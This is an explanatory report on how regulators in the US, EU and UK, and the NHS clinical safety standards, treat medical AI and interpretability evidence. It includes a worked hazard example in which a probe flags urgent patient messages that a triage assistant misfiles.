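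The paper places each function of a product on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level it gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. At the next it steers the user towards an action, such as going to hospital. Above that it takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and at the top it acts alone. The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports these examples:

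| What the software does | Lower potential harm | Higher potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and the severity of harm. The probability can be split into two parts:

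probability of harm = P(wrong output) × P(harm follows | wrong output)

Greater independence mainly raises the second part, because fewer people have a chance to catch the error. Supervision reduces it only if supervisors notice errors. If they did no better than the clinicians in Pavia, they would stop at most 28% of a product's errors, so a supervised function could be nearly as risky as an autonomous one.

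The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. The agency may treat functions for patients as riskier because patients cannot easily check the output. Reviewers would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and drift into directing treatment. They would fault a product for sending everyone to the emergency department, and also for failing to send someone who needs to go.

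A product's position can depend on the clinic's workflow. An assistant directs a nurse's attention if it only suggests the order in which to read messages and she reads them all, but it is in effect acting alone if the clinic lets it put "routine" messages in a queue that nobody opens for three days. The developer would need to know which workflow the clinic plans to use before deciding how much evidence to collect.

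### Does the discussion paper ask for interpretability?

In a discussion paper, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. Developers would first run the finished product through benchmarks covering ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing consistently across groups of patients. None of these elements covers interpretability or requires developers to examine the model's internals. The closest are a test of false confidence and a test of communication that includes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The summaries by Lenz and in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also describe no request for interpretability evidence, although the 30-page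 paper may mention the subject in passing.

Developers might then have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions. They could test the product on past patients' data, run it silently alongside normal care, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case.

The paper's discussion of *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which companies build products, is more relevant to interpretability research. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's summary of the FDA's concerns, manufacturers often have limited information about the architecture, training and data of someone else's model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file, which a manufacturer could cite with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could include the architecture, the origin of the training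 data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups and a commitment to announce updates.

An interpretability finding could fit under known failures. If a developer discovered that its model tends to treat swelling as routine when a patient plays it down, the FDA could consider this when reviewing any product built on that model. But the file would not necessarily give the manufacturer access to the model's activations, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

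The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes that the developer makes to the model. A manufacturer that used a probe as a safeguard would have to validate the probe again for each new version of the model, and perhaps retrain it.

### What people told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

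The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports using the two axes to plan risk management and evidence, but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to decide where a product belongs. It wants objective criteria, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also worries that, with sharp boundaries, a small change in how a company describes a product could greatly change what the company has to prove. Companies might then design around the boundaries instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency" and opposes treating every product for patients as riskier.

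Lawyers and consultants have pointed to gaps. Covington notes that the paper does not specify which generative AI functions count as devices, or how the axes relate to the three existing risk classes. Lenz argues that the FDA should first explain how developers should set acceptance criteria for a product whose outputs vary. Some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

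There is also disagreement about whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics, which sells services to the companies that would save money from the change, strongly favours it. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, although earlier guidance allowed for it.

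Testing before release can miss rare errors. If a system catches all 300 emergencies in a test, its developer can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. But monitoring after release can also be slow to find rare errors, especially if it relies on clinicians reviewing samples of real outputs, as the FDA suggests. Patients would be exposed to the fault in the meantime.

### The European Union

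EU law comes closest to mandating interpretability, because its transparency duties are binding. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

The duty concerns the system's output, and the Act does not prescribe a method for meeting it. A system's instructions must describe its accuracy, known risks and, "where appropriate", its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A manufacturer might therefore comply by providing clear instructions, well-tested confidence scores and results for different groups of patients. A lawyer could argue that some systems need more, but the Act does not explicitly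 require anyone to be able to trace how the model computed its answer.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The article therefore encourages developers to provide interpretability tools but does not require them. The experiments on overreliance suggest that the duty to counter automation bias will be harder to meet.

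These duties apply to medical products through the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That law normally places software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act classes an AI device as high-risk if it needs such an assessment. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork for both laws, and the same body can check both sets of requirements.

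A general-purpose model is not a medical device under EU law unless its developer gives it a medical purpose. But since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The FDA's proposed file, by contrast, would be voluntary.

The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in certain decisions about them. This right covers systems on a separate list, which includes emergency patient triage, but not devices that are high-risk only because of medical device law. Where the right applies, the hospital has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which it could do without studying the model's activations.

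The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028, at the latest. A month later it proposed no longer applying these duties directly to medical devices, so that similar requirements could come through device law instead. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text of the Act before planning around either date.

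### The United Kingdom

British device law requires manufacturers to show that a medical device is safe and performs as intended, but does not mention interpretability. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover products, including software, "intended by the manufacturer to be used for human beings" for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring and treatment. As in the United States, a general-purpose model falls outside the rules until somebody offers it for a medical purpose. NHS organisations and their suppliers must also follow separate clinical safety standards.

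The MHRA's policy goes further than the law. The UK government has asked regulators to apply a principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability", which has no statutory force. The MHRA's programme for reforming software regulation included an interpretability project called Glass Box, which was meant to produce guidance. The MHRA's working group on explainable AI favours simpler models, but the law does not require them.

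The rules may change. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The recommendations will not bind manufacturers unless the government or the MHRA turns them into rules. British and American officials also compared plans for frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

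The two agencies had already agreed with Health Canada on what transparency means for medical devices that use machine learning. Their non-binding 2024 principles define it as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They define explainability separately, as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. A manufacturer can therefore be transparent about a model that nobody can fully explain if it tells users how well the model works, for whom, and where it fails.

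## How can an interpretability finding be used in a clinical safety case?

An interpretability finding can point to a cause of harm that nobody had listed, or support the claim that a safeguard works. It can't show on its own that a product is safe, because that depends on how often patients would be harmed, which nobody can determine from a model's activations. In England, suppliers and NHS organisations already follow a set procedure for arguing that a health IT system is safe. A framework published in November 2025 proposes where explanations of AI could fit into that procedure.

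### How the NHS manages clinical risk

DCB0129 is the standard for manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 is the standard for organisations that deploy them, such as hospitals and GP practices. Both apply in addition to medical device law. Under NHS guidance, manufacturers have to complete DCB0129 even if they have already followed ISO 14971, the risk standard for devices.

Under both standards, a team lists the ways the system could harm patients, rates how severe and how likely each harm is, and adds controls. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if they cannot. The team then rates the remaining risk, called the *residual risk*, and someone authorised to accept it either does so or pays for further controls. The hazard log records each step, and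 the safety case draws on it. After release, the organisation investigates incidents and updates both documents.

A clinical safety officer approves the documents and must be a clinician with a current professional registration. A blog post by the consultancy Safehand, *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), calls this requirement a major strength of the standards, because clinicians who feel personally at risk think harder about a doubtful product.

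The manufacturer's safety case usually leaves some controls that each hospital must put in place itself. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for an app that handles patients' consent forms, has a section for these controls. Similarly, the supplier of a message-sorting assistant can build a flag for urgent messages, but only the clinic can make sure a nurse is there to respond.

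The current versions of the standards date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, so future versions could bind both NHS bodies and IT suppliers. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026) already makes clinical risk management mandatory for suppliers on some NHS contracts.

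Neither DCB0129 nor DCB0160 was written with AI in mind. NHS England held 11 focus groups about the standards in 2025, and all 11 named AI governance as a critical gap. The public consultation announced in NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* closed on 11 September 2026.

Teams rate risks on a grid. This one comes from the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

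| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The death of one patient is "major", and the death of several is "catastrophic". A rating of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the team has to reduce it. A 3 is undesirable, and the team may accept it only if further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. The likelihood levels are defined only in words. "Low", for example, means the harm could occur but usually will not.

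### A framework for explanation evidence

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework. It has five checkpoints and is meant to let safety officers use explanations as evidence without producing new kinds of document.

| Checkpoint | Evidence | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Rankings of the inputs that matter most to the model overall, and checks for bias | Hazard log |
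| Validation | SHAP or LIME explanations of single cases, compared with clinical reasoning | Clinical risk management file and safety case |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' reviews of heat maps or written reasons | Clinical evaluation report, with any new risk added to the hazard log |
| Risk control | A summary that links the findings to controls and residual risks | Safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in the model's explanations over time | Post-market surveillance plan and reports |

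The clinical evaluation report and the surveillance plan belong to medical device regulation, so a supplier whose software is not a device may not have them.

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated system that predicts sepsis. A SHAP analysis shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records a new hazard: the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers add data and retrain the model, after which SHAP shows a better balance and LIME explanations fit what doctors know about sepsis. Both results go into the safety case. After release, the team checks regularly whether the explanations have changed.

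The first step is convincing because a lopsided ranking is a good reason to look for missed patients. But the example does not include the number of patients the model missed before and after retraining, so the safety case would have a chart that looks more sensible, without evidence that the model missed fewer patients. The system was also only an illustration. Gigiu says the framework has yet to be tested in live NHS environments, and plans to build a prototype model next.

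Gigiu recommends starting with lower-risk uses, and classes triage tools as such. That classification seems too lenient, since a patient could die if a triage tool misfiles a message about swollen lips.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much explanations can prove. It calls them "core safety evidence rather than supplementary material", but also "corroborative rather than conclusive". The second description is safer because, as Gigiu acknowledges, SHAP and LIME can give different results when researchers change the sampling. A stable explanation also doesn't guarantee a reliable model. Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, found that the relationship between explanation stability and model reliability depends on the type of model. A team that monitors only explanations after release could therefore miss a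 drop in the model's accuracy.

For language models, Gigiu suggests showing the words a model attended to and summarising its written reasoning, but does not cover probes, SAEs or steering. A safety officer who receives a probe result would have to work out where it belongs in the safety case.

### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose a large clinic uses the assistant to sort 1,000 messages a day. About 200 messages a year describe swelling of the face or mouth after a new medicine, and a test on past messages shows that the assistant files a quarter of them as routine. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The entry in the hazard log might begin like this:

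- *Hazard:* the assistant files an urgent message as routine.
- *Cause:* the model gives too little weight to swelling when the patient plays it down.
- *Effect:* the message waits in the routine queue, and no nurse reads it until the next day.
- *Harm:* the patient's airway closes. One patient could die, so the severity is "major".

Interpretability research could have suggested the cause, for instance if a researcher noticed that the activations for "a bit swollen" were close to those for minor side effects. The team would then rewrite some messages in more and less worried tones and see whether the label changed. If it did, the team could record the cause in the log even if the researcher had misinterpreted the activations.

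To rate the likelihood, the safety officer needs to know how many urgent messages the assistant misfiles (m) and how often such a delay leads to death or permanent injury (q). If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one such injury in a year is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

The assistant misfiles 50 of the 200 messages. If the clinic's doctors estimate q at 1 in 50, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The officer calls that "high", which gives a rating of 4, so the clinic cannot use the assistant for these messages without further controls.

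The supplier offers a probe that flags urgent messages for a nurse to act on at once, and reports a sensitivity of 90%, so the probe would miss 20 of the 200 urgent messages. If it is equally good at catching the messages that the assistant files correctly and those it misfiles, it will catch 45 of the 50 misfiled messages and miss 5. But the probe and the assistant may fail on the same messages. In the worst case, all 20 messages that the probe misses are among the 50 misfiled ones.

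The clinic could also avoid relying on the model for these patients. If a patient's record shows a new prescription in the past month, the clinic's software could send all of that patient's messages to a nurse. Suppose this rule covers 196 of the 200 messages, and the other 4 come from patients who got their medicine elsewhere. The assistant would misfile about 1 of those 4.

| Controls | Urgent messages still misfiled per year | Chance of death or permanent injury in a year | Likelihood | Rating |
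|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 64% | High | 4 |
| Probe, same sensitivity for all messages | 5 | 10% | Low | 3 |
| Probe, worst case | 20 | 33% | Medium | 3 |
| New-prescription rule | 1 | 2% | Low | 3 |
| Rule and probe, with the probe catching 60% of misfiled messages | 0.4 | 0.8% | Very low | 2 |

These figures assume that a nurse phones every patient in time. If nurses overlooked one flag in ten, the number in the second row would rise from 5 messages to 9.5, and the chance of serious injury from 10% to 17%.

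On this grid, a major harm is rated 3 whether its likelihood is "low" or "medium", so the probe alone brings the rating down to 3. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, and the prescription rule is practical, so the clinic could not rely on the probe alone. With both the probe and the rule in place, the officer might accept the residual risk as a 2. A stricter officer could leave the rating at 3, arguing that a 0.8% chance of a death is not "nearly negligible", which is the grid's wording for "very low".

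The manufacturer would need its own risk rating, because a risk that looks very small to each clinic is large for the company. If 100 similar clinics used the assistant with both controls, the chance of at least one such injury among them in a year would be about 55%. The manufacturer is also the only party that can retrain the model.

### What the probe result can support

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. It lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven kinds of evidence, which also include test results, expert judgement and data from live use.

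A high AUROC on labelled messages supports the claim that the assistant's activations differ between urgent and routine messages, so a useful alarm may be possible. The experiment by Basu and colleagues showed that it does not support the claim that the assistant will answer correctly. It also does not establish how many misfiled messages the alarm would catch in this clinic, or whether a nurse would respond to it.

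The safety officer should therefore ask for the probe's sensitivity on real messages the assistant has misfiled, at the cut-off the clinic will use. Two clinicians could label a fresh sample of the clinic's own messages without seeing the output of the assistant or the probe. If the probe caught 45 of 50 misfiled messages, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 78% to 97%. That would justify using it as one control among several. For the probe alone to bring the chance of serious injury below 1%, it would have to catch 99% of misfiled messages. To show that with 95% confidence, the supplier would need about 300 misfiled messages, and the probe would have to catch every one. One clinic would take six years to produce that many, and 100 clinics would take about three weeks.

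When a probe's output conflicts with the assistant's, it is also unclear which is right. Participants in the MHRA's explainability workshop in March 2025 raised this problem about using one AI system to check another, and added that both could be wrong. In the clinic, a nurse resolves the conflict by phoning the patient. The clinic should record the outcomes of these calls, because they are better evidence for the next version of the safety case than the original AUROC.

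### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also adopted safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make. An *inability* argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. A *control* argument is that the system could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system could cause the harm but can be relied on not to.

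The clinic cannot make an inability argument, because the assistant has already misfiled urgent messages. A trustworthiness argument would require evidence that the model reliably recognises danger and acts on it, which interpretability research cannot yet provide. The clinic therefore makes a control argument, which can succeed even if nobody understands why the model misfiles messages, as long as the clinic can count how many misfiled messages the controls catch.

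Clinical safety teams have an easier task than frontier AI developers in one respect, because they have an agreed scale of harm, on which a single death is already "major", and can observe many of the harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that the frontier AI field has no agreed list of hazards. One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves unclear when a lesser fault should count.

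Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, also object that many frontier safety cases begin when a model is ready for release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in testing. Gigiu's framework addresses this objection better because its first checkpoint comes before the design is finished. A researcher who found the message assistant's problem with understated symptoms during training could have it fixed then, instead of leaving every clinic to add controls.

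### Can an explanation decorate a weak argument?

Safety engineers use the term *paper safety* for a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision. Explanations could make this problem worse. For example, the MHRA working group's LIME chart gave plausible reasons for a wrong prediction, and it would have passed the validation checkpoint in Gigiu's framework.

According to the MHRA's later workshop report, XAI methods often do not reveal how a model works, and they add a layer of interpretation that can increase the risk of human error. An explanation is also not compulsory. The report cites a British guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, under which a manufacturer that cannot fully explain a system should justify this and add other safeguards.

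Feakins and colleagues found a similar weakness in a published frontier safety case template, which attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. A SHAP chart in an appendix to a clinical safety case would have the same fault. A safety officer can check for this by asking whether deleting the chart would change any rating in the hazard log. If it wouldn't, the chart isn't supporting the safety case.

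A test provides stronger evidence if it could have contradicted the supplier's claim. Before the test, the supplier and the safety officer should write down the claim, the cut-off and the result that would lead the clinic to refuse the probe. They should also run the same test on a simple classifier that reads only the words of the message, and choose the classifier if it performs as well as the probe.

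A method meant to reveal faults needs a different test. The supplier could prepare ten copies of the assistant and train five of them to file understated symptoms as routine. Without being told which five were faulty, one team of researchers would try to identify them using only the models' internals, while a second team used ordinary test messages. The chance of guessing the right five is 1 in 252. If the first team could not find the faulty copies, a clean result from the same method on the real assistant would add nothing to the safety case. If the second team found them faster, the supplier should rely on ordinary testing for that fault.

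The evidence also has to apply to the version the clinic is running. Lee and colleagues note that another company may update the underlying language model outside the product owner's control. The hazard log should therefore name the model version, and the supplier should rerun the test on a fixed set of labelled messages after every update. Until the supplier has done this, the clinic should not count the probe as a control. The clinic could still count the new-prescription rule, which uses the patient's record and does not depend on the model.

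## What keeps researchers, hospitals and regulators from working together, and what has helped?

The main obstacles to joint work are practical. Researchers cannot easily obtain patients' records or inspect commercial models, universities reward papers more than trials, and nobody has settled who pays for clinicians' time or who is responsible for mistakes. Shared datasets and clinicians who work on a research team have helped in some projects. Most of the larger remedies, such as new oversight bodies, are still proposals, and one of the most ambitious has failed.

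### Access to records and models

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital use patients' records for its own "health care operations" without asking each patient. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, wants that term to include AI model development, and wants more flexible rules for removing patients' identities. Under the current "Safe Harbor" method, a hospital has to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including any date more precise than a year. The developers of a message-sorting assistant would need to know that a patient's lips swelled four days after a new prescription, but a record without dates can't show that. AdvaMed's members would profit from both changes, and patients would lose some protection.

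Another approach is to prepare datasets that many teams can use. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, urged a committee of the US Congress to make more health data available (*Obermeyer Written Testimony*, 2025). He has an interest because he co-founded a non-profit, Nightingale Open Science, and a company, Dandelion Health, to supply such data. There is also independent evidence that shared data can help. The Greek team that studied prostate cancer had no pathologist among its authors, but it named 69 SAE features using outlines that three pathologists had already drawn.

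Models are harder to share. The experiments on steering and probes mostly used open models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama, whose activations anyone can examine, so other researchers can repeat the work. But a finding about a small open model may not hold for the commercial product that a hospital rents. Several developers declined to share their full models for the audit of skin-image classifiers. The FDA has suggested a confidential file on foundation models, but it would be voluntary.

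Hospitals often lack much simpler information, such as which inputs a model uses. In its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, UC San Diego complains that health systems cannot compare the predictors used by different sepsis tools. It describes a sepsis model that performed poorly at several health systems because it relied on prescriptions of intravenous antibiotics, which doctors write when they already suspect an infection. A list of the model's inputs would have been enough to make hospitals suspect this problem, and the supplier could have provided one without releasing the model. The emergency doctor at Duke noticed a similar fault when calls from Sepsis Watch came after orders for blood cultures.

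A language model has no such list, but the two sides could still cooperate without the clinic releasing any records or the supplier sharing its model. The clinic's nurses could write 200 invented messages, half of them describing emergencies in understated terms. The supplier could then run the assistant and its probe on these messages and return the results. However, the clinic would have to trust the supplier's account of the test, and invented messages can differ from real ones in ways that make a probe look more accurate than it is. The physician-written cases in the experiment by Basu and colleagues may have had this effect.

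### What researchers get credit for

Hekler and Buettner argue that academic incentives favour the wrong studies. A paper showing that AI outperforms physicians can get into a prominent journal and attract press coverage, while a study of how physicians work with AI is less dramatic. The pressure to publish quickly also discourages researchers from building a team with clinical and regulatory expertise. Hekler and Buettner want academic research to be *translation-ready*, meaning that others could build on it to bring a tool into care. This would require researchers to find out what patients, clinicians and regulators need before designing a study.

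The proposal is reasonable, but Hekler and Buettner do not test whether studies designed this way reach patients more often. They point out that only 22 of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA had randomised trials. The applicants for these authorisations are usually companies, so the figure is weak evidence about incentives in universities.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured what researchers actually publish. They collected 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from PubMed, a database of medical literature, covering January 2023 to June 2026. Output grew from 52 records in the first quarter to 2,346 in the last, but only 296 records (2.5%) described a randomised, controlled or prospective study. Computer science venues and preprint servers, where researchers publish much of their interpretability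 work, accounted for roughly 790 records and none of these stronger studies. At the average rate they would have had about 20. (PubMed covers only part of the computer science literature, so this is a partial count.)

The studies also fell further behind the technology. Bin Tareaf and colleagues define the *evaluation lag* as the time between the release of the newest model family a study names and the study's publication. The average lag grew from 1.33 quarters, or about four months, to 6.08 quarters, or about eighteen months. Some growth was inevitable, because a model family with no further releases gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset

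1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%

of the expected ageing.

The most rigorous studies were among the most out of date:

| Type of publication | Named only or mainly discontinued models | Specified the model version |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| Reviews | 64.8% | 36.9% |
| Comparisons of models | 24.9% | 83.4% |
| Preprints | 15.6% | 77.3% |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag behind because of researchers' choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families that were still receiving releases, trials were no further behind than other designs. But this comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because it leaves out the trials that slowness affected most. A trial that began with a current model in 2023 could have ended after the developer abandoned it, and would then count as a trial of a discontinued model. The comparison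 also included only 22 trials.

Either way, the lag is a serious problem for testing probes on patients. A probe works on the activations of one version of a model, so a two-year trial could produce excellent evidence about a probe that no hospital can use because the model has since been updated. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. For a probe, the trial would have to test the whole procedure of collecting labelled messages, training the probe and setting the cut-off, which researchers would repeat whenever the supplier updates the model.

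Reporting guidelines are one remedy already tried. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for trials of AI, requires reports to state the algorithm's version. Across all designs, the share of records that specified a version rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026, which is encouraging, although the guidelines may not be the cause. The share for trials, 50%, may be too low if some of them gave the version only in the full text. Bin Tareaf and colleagues want journals to check for the version when a paper is submitted, which would take very little effort.

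### Clinicians' time

Naming every feature in an ordinary SAE could take one physician about 410 hours, and Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch. Hospitals earn most of their income by treating patients, so they have little financial reason to release staff for such work. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review, describes the same difficulty with AI-drafted radiology reports. Clinicians who edit the drafts give developers richer feedback than automatic scores do, but developers would struggle to pay for this editing at every stage.

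Small hospitals have even less time to spare. The American Hospital Association has told the FDA that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor AI tools, MedTech Dive reports. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, believes no health system in the United States can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). Duke checked Sepsis Watch on live data, but that was before the launch.

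Clinicians' involvement in interpretability experiments varies widely. Three physicians judged all 400 cases in the study by Basu and colleagues, whose lead author is also a physician. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had one clinician review four answers, and the Greek team had no clinician. These examples are too few to show how common each level of involvement is, but they suggest that researchers have no common standard for how much clinical review an experiment needs.

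AI companies can afford to pay for clinicians' time. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations published in 2025, and the physicians wrote the criteria for marking the answers. Microsoft has a health research unit, where Bouzid and colleagues studied the features of a radiology model. Clinicians inside a company can also reach the engineers who can change the model, while outside advisers often cannot. However, a benchmark like HealthBench tests only a model's answers, and clinicians employed by the company may find it harder to publish unwelcome results.

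Clinicians' time is more useful when many teams can reuse their work. After a radiologist marked the dangerous wrong answers, Wind and colleagues could score more than 40,000 answers from 34 models without asking the radiologist again. Names for SAE features are harder to reuse, because many features may not reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. A hospital that can offer a few hundred hours should probably spend most of them labelling patients' messages, because researchers can use those labels with any model. Its clinicians could then name only the features that seem to explain an error.

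### Words with several meanings

Even when researchers, clinicians and regulators find time to meet, they can misunderstand one another because they use the same words differently. In machine learning, a "validation set" is the data developers use to compare versions of a model during development. In device regulation, validation means showing that a product meets its users' needs in its intended use. A doctor who hears that a team has validated a probe may assume that it improved patients' outcomes. An engineer may use "sensitivity" to mean how much a model's output changes when its input does, while a doctor usually means the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies.

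The literature shows a similar separation. Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked at which themes occurred together in the records they collected, using a measure called *lift*:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The themes fell into two groups of nine. One was technical and included prompting, reasoning and document retrieval. The other included explainability, regulation, human oversight and deployment. The only strong link between the groups was between hallucination and retrieval, which occurred together 3.95 times as often as chance would predict (a lift of 3.95), because retrieval is the usual technical response to hallucination. Papers that combine the two groups' concerns seem to be fairly rare, though the researchers may still talk to each other.

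Trade and professional groups have asked for common definitions. BIO (2025), which represents biotechnology companies, welcomed the FDA's glossary of digital health and AI terms and wants the agency to define more terms. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, adopted a policy of working with regulators, developers and specialist societies on standards for validation and explainability in decision support (AMA).

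Common definitions would make formal documents clearer, but they help less when people don't realise they are using a word differently. The team in Trondheim made progress by showing clinicians a rough prototype, which let people point at a clenched fist without first agreeing on what "explanation" meant. Researchers can also state a result instead of using the ambiguous word. For example, "The probe caught 45 of the 50 urgent messages that the assistant misfiled at this clinic" is harder to misunderstand than "we validated the probe".

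### Permission to test

A team that wants to test a probe in a clinic may need several kinds of permission. To use old messages, it needs lawful access to patients' data. Running the probe silently on new messages does not change anyone's care, but the software still reads private records. Once nurses can see the flags, the experiment can affect patients, so an ethics committee has to consider the risks, and device law may apply as well. These limits can stop researchers from studying what they want to. The Norwegian team could show clinicians a prediction only after they had decided on treatment, so it could not study clinicians who were still undecided.

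Device rules can also influence what companies build. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* describe developers who remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid giving specific probabilities so that the FDA will not treat their software as a device. If that is common, a company would have a reason to leave out a probe's score even if nurses would find it useful. The foundation, which generally favours less regulation, blames the rules for worse patient outcomes. But removing an alert harms patients only if the alert would have worked, and the device rules exist partly to ensure that this is tested.

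A *regulatory sandbox* lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, so that both can find problems early. The MHRA's AI Airlock is the main British example. Its explainability workshop reached more cautious conclusions about explanations than many developers would have liked, but it did give regulators a clearer account of the problem.

It is too early to say whether the Airlock helps patients. Acceptance into the programme does not mean a product is approved, and the second phase covered only seven technologies in a year. A regulator can learn about a type of fault from a sandbox of that size, but cannot use it to examine every product. In the United States, University of California Health, which has six academic health centres, has asked the government for a similar programme (UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory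 sandboxes*, 2026).

In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include technology companies and hospitals, planned to set up "assurance labs" to test AI products independently, but it has scrapped them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes several difficulties. The labs raised intellectual property problems, especially if academic medical centres hosted them, because a centre might be developing a competing product. Critics, including the venture capital firm a16z, said that leaders from Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic would gain too much control over which start-ups could enter the market. The FDA also withdrew from its role in CHAI, and some Trump administration officials objected to CHAI's ties to the previous administration. Any future testing body would need to be independent of the companies whose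 products it tests and of their competitors.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, another former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS they supported the plan (*Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). Gottlieb had already warned in AEI's *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine* that classifying advanced tools as devices could keep them out of electronic patient records.

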